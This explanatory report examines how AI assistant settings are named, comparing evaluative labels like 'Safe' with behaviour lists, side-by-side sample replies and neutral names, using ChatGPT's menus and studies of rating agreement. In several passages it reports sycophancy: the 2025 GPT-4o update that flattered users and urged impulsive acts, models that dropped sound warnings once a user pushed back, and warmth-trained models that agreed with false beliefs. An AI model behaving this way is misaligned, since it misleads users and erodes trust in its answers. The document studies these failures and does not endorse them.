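# Alternatives to evaluative labels for AI assistant settings: behaviour lists, sample responses and neutral names

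## What is an evaluative label on an AI setting, and what can replace it?

An evaluative label on an AI assistant setting is a name, such as "safe", "honest", "balanced" or "unfiltered", that conveys praise or a warning without describing what the option does. A company can replace it with a list of the behaviours that change, sample replies shown side by side, or a neutral name. Few experiments directly compare these replacements on AI settings. Most of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring fields, such as content filters, privacy notices, food labels and medical decision aids, and applies only partly to AI settings.

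A setting is a control that changes how an assistant behaves across conversations, unlike an instruction typed into a single chat. An option is one of the choices a setting offers. A user makes an informed choice when they can predict what the option they pick will do and it fits their own preferences. Even a user who correctly predicts what an option does can pick the wrong one because its name sounds more responsible.

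### Describing and recommending

When a company gives an option an evaluative label, it describes the option vaguely and also recommends it or discourages people from choosing it.

As a description, the label "Safe" amounts to a claim that somebody will come to less harm. It doesn't specify who, what kind of harm the company has in mind, or what the assistant gives up to prevent it. It is much clearer as a recommendation, since few people set out to choose an unsafe option. It also makes the option next to it on a menu look dangerous, even if the company never calls it that. Some users will read "Unfiltered" as a warning and others as a promise that nobody is holding anything back. If the assistant still refuses some requests under that option, the name is also false.

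A label can describe a setting, recommend it, or do both. "Recommended" only recommends, while "Use fewer emojis" almost entirely describes. One could test a label as a description by asking two strangers whether a reply fits it and checking whether they agree. One could test it as a recommendation by swapping the names of two options without changing their behaviour and checking whether people's choices follow the names. Separate tests are useful because a replacement label may fix one problem but not the other.

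### An example: questions about medicines

An assistant might have a setting for questions about medicines with two options, "Safe" and "Unfiltered". Under "Safe", the assistant explains what a medicine is for and lists common side effects, but it leaves out doses and interactions with other medicines and refers the user to a pharmacist. Under "Unfiltered", it adds the usual adult dose and the known interactions. Under both, it urges users to get emergency help if they describe an overdose.

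Users could not work this out from the names. A woman who manages her father's tablets and wants to know whether any of them interact badly might well choose "Safe" because she is careful, and so switch off what she needs.

Here is the same setting rewritten in each of the three ways, in one line each:

- **Behaviour list:** "A leaves out doses and interactions; B gives both; under either, the assistant urges emergency help for an overdose."
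- **Sample responses** to the prompt "How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?": under A, "Check the packet or ask a pharmacist"; under B, "Most adults can take up to 1,200 mg a day without a prescription, but it can cause bleeding if you also take warfarin."
- **Neutral identifiers:** "Medicines A" and "Medicines B".

An operational description states what the assistant does under an option, concretely enough for someone to check it against the assistant's replies. A behaviour list is an operational description that separates the behaviours that change from those that do not. A sample response is a reply that the assistant produced to a stated prompt under a given option, shown so that users can compare options. (The two sample responses above are invented, like the setting.) A neutral identifier is a letter, a number or an arbitrary word that is meant to tell options apart without ranking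 them.

The list and the samples supply the description that "Safe" lacked. The letters only remove the recommendation, so a user who sees "Medicines A" and "Medicines B" with nothing underneath is worse informed than before. A neutral name therefore needs a list or a sample beside it.

### What current products call their options

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has every kind of name on its menus, and OpenAI publicly explains most of them. One company's menus are enough to test the distinctions, but they don't show how common each kind of name is across the industry. The table sorts the main names as of late October 2026, along with one mode of Grok, xAI's assistant.

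| Name | Kind of name | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical | Evaluative, with some description | Tone, and a little of the content |
| More or less Warm, Enthusiastic | Between evaluative and operational | Tone |
| More or less Headers & Lists, Emojis | Operational | Format |
| Allow low-risk actions | Evaluative | What ChatGPT does without asking |
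| "Adult mode" (shelved) | Age-based | What ChatGPT would have agreed to write |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Age-based | What ChatGPT will discuss and how it helps |
| Spicy (Grok) | Evaluative | Willingness to produce sexual material |
| Sol, Terra, Astra | Close to neutral | Which model answers |

ChatGPT's personalization menu begins with style presets. OpenAI offers a Default and six "personalities", each with a short "What to expect" list and a row in a table of example replies. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists a seventh, Nerdy, which is no longer on OpenAI's page. Most of the names are mildly evaluative. "Efficient" names a quality almost everyone wants in an assistant, and "Candid" may suggest that the other styles are less candid. OpenAI also praises the Default by describing it as "clear and neutral".

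According to OpenAI, a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Personalities mainly set the manner of a reply, though the Candid style also affects content, because it includes pointing out risks and gaps in a user's plan. OpenAI adds that the chosen style does not carry over to a requested email or piece of code, and that a saved memory can override it, so even a user who understands a style's name can predict only some of the replies.

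In December 2025 OpenAI added finer controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, each with the options more, less and default, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Warmth is harder to check than the number of emojis, but OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that choosing less warmth makes the tone more emotionally neutral without changing the length or completeness of the replies. Stating what stays the same is useful because a user might reasonably fear that a colder assistant would also be less thorough.

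The closest thing to "Safe" on ChatGPT's menus is the permission setting "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe it as the default for plugins, which connect ChatGPT to outside apps and data. From September 14, new connections to a user's health data follow the user's general plugin setting. Under the default, ChatGPT uses the data whenever they are relevant without asking each time, but it asks before a sensitive step such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. This explanation describes what ChatGPT does, while the setting's name makes a judgement that people may dispute. Someone with a condition they keep private could regard ChatGPT's reading of the record as the risk, whether or not it sends the email. OpenAI's reason for the change was that more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use the data without asking. That figure is evidence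 that the arrangement is popular, but not that it is low risk.

Some names in the same release notes are close to neutral identifiers. Sol, Terra and Astra are models, the underlying systems that produce the replies, and a newcomer could not guess from the names which is strongest.

Some settings are named for the age of the people allowed to use them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an "adult mode" in October 2025 and compared it to the treatment of R-rated films, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*. The mode was to allow erotica for verified adults. By March 26, 2026, OpenAI had put it on hold indefinitely after objections from staff and investors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI first wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional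 attachment. In September the plan still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Users would have known from the name who could switch the mode on, but "adult" is only a euphemism for its content. An adult who wanted plain dose figures for her father's medicines might have supposed that an "adult mode" would provide them. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* contrasts OpenAI's caution with Grok's "Spicy" mode, whose name also only hints at the content but makes it sound appealing.

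OpenAI has launched a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It puts users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 18, 2026). This makes it hardly a setting for teenagers, and Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, called it "your default experience", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Adults whom the system misjudges can leave by verifying their age, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*. Parents who link their accounts can manage some of the controls.

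OpenAI's announcement uses an evaluative label, "age-appropriate safeguards", but also commits the company to specific behaviours. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and it may redirect a pupil who is trying to shortcut an assignment towards step-by-step help. A tester can check behaviours like these, although TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI cannot promise an appropriate reply every time.

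Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that its guardrails were not working as promised, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports failures in five key areas. So a fuller description can be as false as a bare label, but it gives outsiders something definite to test.

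Whether a setting changes the assistant's tone or its conduct probably matters more than the kind of word used to label it. A user who picks "Quirky" and dislikes the jokes can notice the mistake from one reply, but may never notice a mistake about conduct. The woman who chose "Safe" gets a courteous answer about her father's tablets and can't tell from it that the other option would have added a warning. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it suggests that evaluative names do the least damage on style menus and the most on settings that control what the assistant withholds or does without being asked.

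### How people read "unsafe" and "toxic"

There is some evidence that evaluative labels describe settings vaguely. The study closest to AI settings is *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and the online marketplace eBay. The researchers built a prototype form on which users could report a problem with an AI feature by picking from preset reasons. They interviewed 13 eBay buyers and sellers for about an hour each. Each participant imagined meeting a fault, such as a biased or inaccurate reply, and reported it aloud while the researchers watched.

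Participants did not understand "Unsafe" well. They thought mainly of physical danger, while the researchers had also meant online threats such as harassment and bullying. When the preset read "Harmful or unsafe", people also ticked "Offensive or inappropriate". Frik and colleagues recommend regrouping the presets as "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", which drops the word "unsafe" but keeps the labels evaluative. Elsewhere on the form, participants found "Not what I was looking for" vague and were more interested in specific complaints such as "Left out important info". They also liked short labels, and nearly all preferred "Technical problem" to "There was a technical problem".

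The study used a feedback form, where a person has a reply in front of them and needs a word for what went wrong. A person at a settings menu has to predict replies that do not exist yet. That looks harder, so the confusion could be worse there, but the study did not test this. The study also had only thirteen participants, and the shopping site it used may itself have brought physical hazards to mind.

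The available figures come from content filtering. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

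Some of the disagreement was related to participants' identities and experiences. With other traits held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. People who had only witnessed such content were less likely to rate a comment toxic. The word "toxic" also contributed to the disagreement. In a pilot survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "hateful", "offensive" or "toxic". "Toxic" drew the widest range of answers, including whether the comment was constructive or on topic.

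Some of this evidence overstates the problem. Kumar and colleagues deliberately oversampled comments that people were likely to dispute, and requiring five people to give the same score on a five-point scale is a strict test of agreement. People can often agree on clear cases, since agreement in another pilot was 90% for the comments that an automated classifier scored as least toxic, compared with about 65% in the most disputed ranges. The raters also judged strangers' comments, not an assistant's replies. The evidence therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that if a company promises "less toxic" replies, two users are likely to expect different things, especially in the borderline cases where a setting would make a difference. It shows how well an evaluative label describes a setting, but neither study measured whether the label makes people more likely to choose it.

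Another result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that being more specific is not enough to fix the problem. Raters who called a comment toxic also said why, choosing from insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexual harassment. Among the comments that all five raters found toxic, all five chose the same categories in only 0.4% of cases. A behaviour list that replaced "less toxic" with "fewer insults and threats" would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place. "Leaves out dose figures" is a safer entry, because a reader can check whether the reply contains a dose.

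## How is a list of changed behaviours written and kept true?

A list of changed behaviours is harder to check than a single reply because it covers replies the assistant has not written yet. To write the list, a company has to run the assistant under each option, count what it does and describe the differences in words that users understand. It has to repeat this work after publishing the list because it will keep changing the assistant.

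Most methods for writing a list of changed behaviours and keeping it accurate come from research that compares AI models with each other. Using them to compare two options in one assistant's settings is a small extension, but it is largely untested.

### Choosing the prompts

The test prompts should resemble what users send. A company can draw them from its own logs if its privacy rules allow it, while outsiders need a public collection. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared models on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models' replies they prefer. They filtered the prompts by hand, partly to remove offensive content and personal details.

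A fair sample for the medicines setting would include many routine questions that the assistant answers the same way under both options. Testers who keep only the questions on which the options differ will exaggerate the difference. Parikh (2026) chose test conversations in roughly this way for *Conduct Under Pressure*, which compares how 60 models respond when a user keeps pushing them to give up a correct fact, write something they should refuse or cheer on a bad plan. That selection suited the study because conversations in which every model behaves alike don't show how the models differ. But the resulting rates describe difficult conversations, and a company should not print such rates as if they described ordinary use.

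Some of the tests should run for several turns. In one of Parikh's conversations, a user says they are leaving nursing school in their last semester to run an online shop. Every GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 model cautioned the user for two turns, then apologised for the caution when the user asked it to be happy for them. A tester who stopped after the first reply would have recorded only that these models warn people about risky plans.

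An assistant can also answer the same prompt differently on different days, so testers should send each prompt more than once. Parikh ran every conversation twice with each model. About 90% of the time, both runs had the same result on whether the model kept its position.

### Defining what to count

Testers next need a code for each behaviour, which is a written definition with a rule for doubtful cases. A code for doses might be "The reply states how much of a named medicine to take at once or in a day." Under this code, "two tablets" counts but "follow the packet" does not. Without such a rule, the rate would depend on which tester counted.

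Parikh's study shows how much work good definitions take. Parikh read 40 conversations, noted 97 kinds of behaviour and merged them into a smaller set. Six AI models then applied this draft to every conversation, and Parikh used their disagreements to find ambiguous definitions. Parikh revised the codebook once and froze it before producing any of the reported results. It has one code for whether the model held its position or gave way, and 17 for how it did so. The AI coders had to support every label with an exact quotation, and they did not see which model they were reading. People who code replies for a settings menu should likewise not know which option produced each reply, because they may read a reply more kindly if they know it came from "Safe".

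Researchers measure agreement between coders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Each AI coder agreed closely with Parikh on whether the model had held its position, at 0.84 to 0.91 across 198 conversations. Agreement on manner was lower, at 0.46 among three people who coded the same fifty conversations and 0.66 among the six AI coders. After Parikh settled the disputes under a single set of rules, the human figure rose to 0.79, but Parikh acknowledges that this mostly measures how consistently one person made the rulings.

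Agreement varied widely between codes, which the averages don't show. Before Parikh settled any disagreements, all three people agreed with the AI majority at about 0.9 on whether a model had conceded the point, but at less than 0.2 on whether it had "explained" its position. A company should leave a behaviour with such low agreement off its list, even if users want to know about it. It also has to have people try the codes to find out which ones they apply inconsistently. When Parikh asked three other AI models to predict which codes two readers would apply alike, their rankings were only weakly related to the actual results, and with 17 codes that relation could have been due to chance.

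High agreement among AI coders is not enough either. Parikh tried a third version of the codebook and dropped it because it increased the AI coders' agreement with each other but not with people.

Coding would probably be easier for the medicines setting than these figures suggest, since a dose is easier to spot than an expression of empathy. A non-specialist can tell whether a reply contains a dose, but a pharmacist would have to judge whether the dose is correct. Parikh likewise warns that medical, legal or financial material needs expert coders.

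### Finding behaviours that nobody thought of

A team that writes all its own codes will count only the behaviours it expected to find, but software can suggest others. Feedback Forensics has an AI judge compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the one that shows a trait more, such as "is more verbose" or "refuses to answer the question". Users can supply their own traits or have the software propose new ones with an earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which searches pairs of replies for differences and describes them in plain phrases. A related method, VibeCheck, looks for differences in "vibe" between models.

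Findeis and colleagues score each trait from −1 to 1. The score combines agreement beyond chance with the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference. With chance set at one half, as they set it, the arithmetic reduces to something simple: the share of pairs in which the model showed the trait more, minus the share in which it showed it less. If option B gave the more specific dose in 65 of 100 pairs, option A did in 5 and the rest were ties, B would score 0.60. (These figures are invented.)

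The researchers tried this on the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and on an experimental version that competed on Chatbot Arena. The experimental version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, 0.95 for a more enthusiastic tone and −0.37 for more formal language. Those phrases could go into a draft behaviour list almost unchanged.

But this kind of score measures how consistently one version exceeds the other, not by how much. An option that added three words to every reply would score close to 1 for verbosity, although no user would notice. The method is therefore better for finding candidate behaviours than for writing the final text, which needs rates.

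### From counts to a sentence

A behaviour rate is the share of test prompts on which the assistant shows a given behaviour under a given option. In an invented example, testers ask the assistant 100 questions about medicines under each option, and it gives a dose in 22 replies under A and 81 under B.

A different hundred questions would have produced slightly different counts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how different. For a rate *p* from *n* prompts, its two ends are

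(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For A this gives 0.230 ± 0.080, or 15 to 31%. For B it gives 0.799 ± 0.076, or 72 to 87%. The intervals are far apart, so the difference between the options is not an accident of which questions the testers happened to draw. The intervals don't allow for a badly chosen pool of questions or for mistakes in coding.

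In plain words, the result is "When you ask about a medicine, the assistant gives a dose about one time in five under A and about four times in five under B." The line in the opening example, "A leaves out doses", is simpler but would be false for 22 questions in 100.

A user might ask which one in five, and testers can find out by reading the 22 exceptions. If 19 of them concerned medicines sold without a prescription, the company could write "A gives doses mainly for medicines you can buy without a prescription", which helps a user more than the rate alone. The testers would first have to check this on new questions, because anyone who searches 22 replies for a pattern is likely to find one. The whole list needs the same check, because a team that compares 40 behaviours at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false differences even if the options are identical. Parikh froze the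 codebook, then wrote six new conversations and tested the findings again. Four of the six manners that had differed reliably between companies in the first set also did so in the second.

A line about what stays the same needs more evidence than a line about what changes. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions mention an overdose, and the assistant urges emergency help in all 20 under each option. The lower bound of the Wilson interval is still only 84%, so the assistant might fail about one time in six. After 1,000 successes in a row, the lower bound would be 99.6%. A company that wants to promise emergency help "under either option" has to test that behaviour on a separate, much larger set of prompts.

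Finally, somebody has to test the wording on readers. The company could show people the list and a few new prompts, then ask what the assistant would do under each option. If many readers think the sentence about doses means that A withholds doses specifically for their own medicine, or that "a dose" means a warning about overdoses, the sentence needs rewriting even though the numbers behind it are right.

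Mozilla's Firefox browser has a behaviour list in its tracking-protection menu, which offers Standard, Strict and Custom settings. For Standard and Strict, the menu lists what the browser blocks, such as social media trackers, cross-site cookies and cryptominers, which are scripts that use a visitor's computer to earn cryptocurrency. Mozilla also warns that Strict may break some sites. The list gives someone with a broken page a better idea of what to turn off than the names alone would. Such a list is easier to keep accurate for a browser than for an AI assistant, because a browser that blocks a known tracker generally does so every time, whereas an assistant may state a dose in one reply and leave it out of the next.

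### ChatGPT's "What to expect" lists

The "What to expect" list under each of ChatGPT's six personality styles is the closest thing to a behaviour list on a current assistant. The six lists have 20 lines in total, and roughly twelve contain something a tester could look for in a reply.

| Style | What a tester could check | What is praise, tone or intention |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Business jargon; workplace verb forms in languages that have them | "polished, precise phrasing"; "clear structure" |
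| Friendly | Trade-offs and likely outcomes; an occasional clarifying question | Guidance "aimed at" helping users decide for themselves |
| Candid | Risks, gaps and trade-offs, with suggestions; less small talk | "Straightforward answers"; "blunt honesty" |
| Quirky | Jokes; metaphors, stories or thought experiments | "Real answers"; making serious topics more fun |
| Efficient | The answer first, then the reasoning; problems split into inputs, levers and outputs; occasional citations | "direct" answers and "concise" reasoning |
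| Cynical | Possibly a sarcastic remark | A tone that is irreverent but "not hostile" |

The best line is probably the one for Efficient, which says the answer comes first and the reasoning afterwards, because two strangers could agree on whether a reply does that. In the right-hand column, OpenAI often replaces one evaluative word with another. For example, it summarises Candid as giving "honest feedback", which a user could not check. "Precise" can also mislead, because OpenAI applies it to phrasing, but Infobae's *Activa la personalidad de ChatGPT que más te guste* (2026) recommends Professional for situations that require precision, which a reader could easily take to mean accuracy.

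Even the checkable lines lack rates, so an "occasional" clarifying question could mean one reply in three or one in fifty. Few lines make a comparison, and Default has no list, so users can't tell what they would gain or lose by switching from it. OpenAI mentions trade-offs under both Friendly and Candid, which doesn't help users choose between them. Friendly's list doesn't mention warmth, although OpenAI's one-line summary of the style begins with "Warm". OpenAI's example replies may convey tone better than the lists do.

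Candid's line about risks should be tested over several turns, because the OpenAI models that apologised to the nursing student had given clear warnings at first. Parikh tested those models without ChatGPT's styles, so Candid might keep warning for longer. Users who pick Candid to talk them out of mistakes would want to know whether it does.

### Does a style leave accuracy alone?

OpenAI says that a personality "does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do, or the safety rules", and that the finer controls also leave a user with "the same capabilities".

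Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) give a reason to want more than this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite the assistant's replies in a warmer style without altering their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions factual questions.

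The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When the user mentioned a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap grew to 11 points. But the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A company that checked only capabilities and safety rules would have found almost nothing wrong. OpenAI's sentence covers only those two things, so it could be true of a style that made ChatGPT less accurate.

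None of this shows that the Friendly style does so. Training changes the model itself, while picking a style seems mainly to change the model's instructions. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, compares ChatGPT's presets to such instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of the original models written instructions to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, though one model lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. The models were all from 2024, and the researchers accept that companies may train commercial products more carefully than they did.

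By contrast, models trained for a colder style had error rates that ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. So people who turn warmth up may have more reason to ask about accuracy than those who worry about losing something by turning it down.

OpenAI could settle this for ChatGPT with the procedure above, by asking it questions with known answers under Default and under each style, including some in which the user is sad or mistaken, and counting the errors. If the rates matched, OpenAI could write "Friendly makes no more factual errors than Default in our tests", which would be more useful than the sentence about capabilities.

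### Side effects that spread

A careful team might think to test how a style affects accuracy, but nobody would have listed the side effect described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins oddly often. OpenAI traced much of this to Nerdy, a style it has since retired, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. While training its models to adopt the style, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors with creatures in them.

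Mentions of goblins then spread to replies outside the Nerdy style. As they rose during training in replies written with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without those instructions. OpenAI thinks it then reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's own replies as training material. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy style, mentioned the creatures even more than the model before it.

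The goblins are harmless, but the mechanism behind them is a problem for behaviour lists. It shows that at least one style involved training as well as instructions, so the distinction between the Oxford experiments and a preset is less clear than it looks. It also means a company could accidentally change other options when training the assistant for one. Testers who compared Nerdy with Default would have underestimated the effect of Nerdy, because Default was changing in the same direction. To catch this, they would need to compare each option with its own earlier replies as well as with the other options.

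### Settings that combine

Testers usually vary one setting at a time, but users combine settings. ChatGPT has seven styles including Default, and Engadget reported four finer controls with three options each. That makes 7 × 3⁴, or 567, combinations, not counting custom instructions or saved memories. A user who picks Efficient and also asks for more warmth has a combination that OpenAI's lists do not describe.

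Memories and instructions can also change how the assistant behaves. In the medicines example, a user might choose A months after telling the assistant, "Always give me exact figures." The assistant might then give doses far more often than one time in five. Users cannot tell from OpenAI's general warning about saved memories which lines of the list no longer apply to them.

No company can test every combination of settings and instructions, but it could test the common ones, along with a few instructions that plainly conflict with the setting, and decide which should take precedence. For a setting that controls what the assistant withholds, making the outcome predictable would be better than describing an unpredictable one. The list could then include a line such as "A saved instruction to give exact figures does not override A." The company should also say whether it measured its rates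 on a fresh account, since few users have one.

### Updates that leave the text behind

A list can also become false when the underlying model changes, even if nobody edits the list. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. ChatGPT had no menu of styles yet, though OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities in its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. No published list became false that week, but a list for any option running on GPT-4o could have.

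OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. None of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. A company that only re-runs the codes behind its existing list could make the same mistake. An update may change a behaviour that isn't on the list, so somebody also has to read new replies with an open mind.

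OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It concedes that its release notes contained too little information, and it promised to announce later updates, subtle or not, and explain their known limitations. When it told users that they were back on the earlier version, it described that version's behaviour as "more balanced", which is another evaluative label.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an annual check would not be enough. Findeis and colleagues found that the personality of OpenAI's chat models changed more over time than that of Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. More recently, Parikh found that Anthropic's models had held their position in every conversation since the 4.5 generation, until Claude Opus 5.5 gave way to the nursing student in both runs. That is one model and two runs, but it shows why a company can't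 assume that a new model will behave like the old one.

A company can rerun a fixed set of prompts at every update. Suppose after an update the assistant gives a dose under A in answer to 38 of the 100 questions. The interval is now 29 to 48%, which excludes one in five, so the company must either correct the assistant or rewrite the sentence. A date and a model name beside the list would at least let users see when the list has missed an update.

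### Who could audit a list?

The company has the real prompts and the exact product, but it also has a stake in the result. Outsiders are more independent but lack that access. They can use the software published by Findeis and colleagues, and the conversations, codebook and labels released by Parikh. An audit does not need a large institution, since Parikh coded replies from 60 models with two student assistants and substantial help from AI. People had to write the definitions and label a small reference set, and machines could do most of the counting.

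Access is harder. Parikh used the models through the developer interface, without a consumer product around them. Someone auditing a settings menu has to test the product itself, with the option switched on and the memory in a known state, because the company may not publish the instructions behind each option. Common Sense Media has tested ChatGPT for Teens, so an outside group can examine a consumer version. Such a group could count doses under A and B, but it would have to guess what users ask when writing its prompts.

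Auditors also need old replies. Findeis and colleagues could examine the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick after it had disappeared, because Chatbot Arena had published a set of its answers. They gave the same prompts to the public version and compared the answers. If a company kept and released dated replies from each option in a setting, an outsider could check a complaint about last month's behaviour in the same way. Otherwise, users who think that "A" has changed have only their own chats as evidence.

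## What do sample responses side by side show, and what do they hide?

A behaviour list can show users that the assistant gives doses less often under A, but not how it declines. To use two invented replies, it might say "I can't help with that" or "A pharmacist can check this against your father's other tablets, often over the phone." A tester would code both as giving no dose, so they would affect the behaviour rate equally, but a worried daughter would probably put up with the second for longer. A sample response shows her the difference because she can read the reply itself.

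Samples also convey degree. OpenAI's list for the Cynical style describes an irreverent tone that is "not hostile", which could cover anything from dry understatement to mockery. The example replies are more informative. When a user asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT's Cynical reply calls the animal a "trash panda" and the project a waste of several months. The Efficient reply calls the idea "Possible but limited" and explains that raccoons lack the necessary shoulder rotation. Most people could tell from these two replies which style would annoy them.

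Readers can't easily tell from one sample how the assistant generally behaves. They can see a reply's length, tone and choice of facts, but not whether each comes from the option, the prompt or chance. Another of OpenAI's prompts asks for quick advice before a big presentation. ChatGPT's advice includes taking a breath under six of the seven styles, but under Efficient it suggests repeating one core message instead. This may mean that Efficient gives more substantial advice, but a second Efficient reply could have recommended breathing too. If OpenAI printed two replies from each style, readers could compare the differences between styles with the differences within one.

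Anyone who publishes samples has to decide which prompts to use, how many replies to generate, and whether to print typical replies or striking ones. They also have to decide whether to show everyone the same samples or let users try their own prompts.

### ChatGPT's table of example replies

OpenAI publishes a fixed table of 63 example replies, covering nine prompts in seven styles. Three of the prompts are conversational, three ask for a small computer game and three ask for information, such as whether ants farm fungi. OpenAI doesn't state which model wrote the replies, how many it generated or how it chose which to publish.

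The prompts are short and familiar, so readers can concentrate on the style. But none of them asks about a risky or contested topic, such as a medicine or an election, states something false, or requests something ChatGPT might refuse. If the safety rules are the same in every style, as OpenAI could argue, sample refusals would show readers that the styles agree on substance and how much their wording differs. The wording could matter to readers, since someone who enjoys a sarcastic answer about raccoons might be put off by a sarcastic refusal.

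The prompts also don't include a request for a "gut check" on a plan or a draft, which is the situation for which OpenAI most recommends Candid. The raccoon question comes closest. Under Candid, ChatGPT answers "not really" and adds that there are a few "blockers", but OpenAI ends the sample before ChatGPT names any.

OpenAI shortens many other replies too. In at least 35 of the 63 cells, readers get only the opening of a reply, or a note that there was no introduction. These include all 21 replies to the requests for games, which leave out the code, and all seven explanations of photosynthesis. The cuts save space, but they remove most of what a reader would need to compare how long or complete the replies are. They probably also make the styles look more different than they are, since a joke at the start of a long explanation takes up most of a one-sentence sample. The game prompts are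 an odd choice because styles do not carry over to code, so a third of the table covers requests where style matters least.

Some of the samples don't match the lists. OpenAI promises a "formal tone" under Professional, but ChatGPT's Professional reply about a rainy day begins "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here". Other Professional replies offer to "sanity-check" a text message and warn that a raccoon won't become "a furry little Serena Williams". The supposedly neutral Default style introduces a text adventure as a "one-file space romp" and adds a rocket emoji. A user who read only the list would expect Professional to be stiffer than it is in the samples.

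These samples give readers a reason to doubt the list that they would not have had from reading it alone, which is a good argument for publishing both. They do not prove that the list is wrong, because a few replies can't refute a claim about a general tendency.

Another example reply shows the opposite problem. Under Friendly, ChatGPT predicts that a trained raccoon would be a "fuzzy chaos gremlin". Nobody could have discovered ChatGPT's habit of mentioning gremlins from one such reply, because readers will take it for a joke about raccoons, and it may be nothing more.

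### How many samples does a rare behaviour need?

OpenAI's list for Friendly includes "an occasional clarifying question or two", but none of the nine Friendly samples contains a question. This is only weak evidence that the list is inaccurate, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the assistant shows a behaviour in a share *p* of its replies. If testers draw *n* replies independently, the chance that all of them lack the behaviour is

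(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in 5% of replies, it will be absent from all three samples about 86% of the time (0.95³ = 0.857). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need 59 replies, because 0.95ⁿ falls to 0.05 when *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

| Behaviour rate | Chance that three samples all lack it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 5 |
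| 20% | 51% | 14 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 299 |

For low rates, the last column is roughly three divided by the rate.

Only five of the nine Friendly samples appear to be complete, and a clarifying question might well come at the end of a reply. Even if ChatGPT asked such a question in 45% of its Friendly replies, five replies in a row would lack one about 5% of the time, so the samples rule out very little.

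The formula also holds only if testers draw their prompts at random from what users ask. Testers therefore need 59 prompts, not 59 replies to one prompt. If an assistant gives bad advice only about blood thinners, testers won't find the problem in a thousand replies about hay fever tablets.

Few users will read 59 replies on a settings page, and fewer still will read 59 for each option. So a company can't rely on samples to tell users about rare behaviours and has to state a measured rate instead. It can still show a sample of an important rare behaviour if it adds a line such as "About one reply in twenty looks like this". Without that line, a user who saw the behaviour in one of three samples might reasonably guess that it happens a third of the time.

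### How a company could mislead with genuine replies

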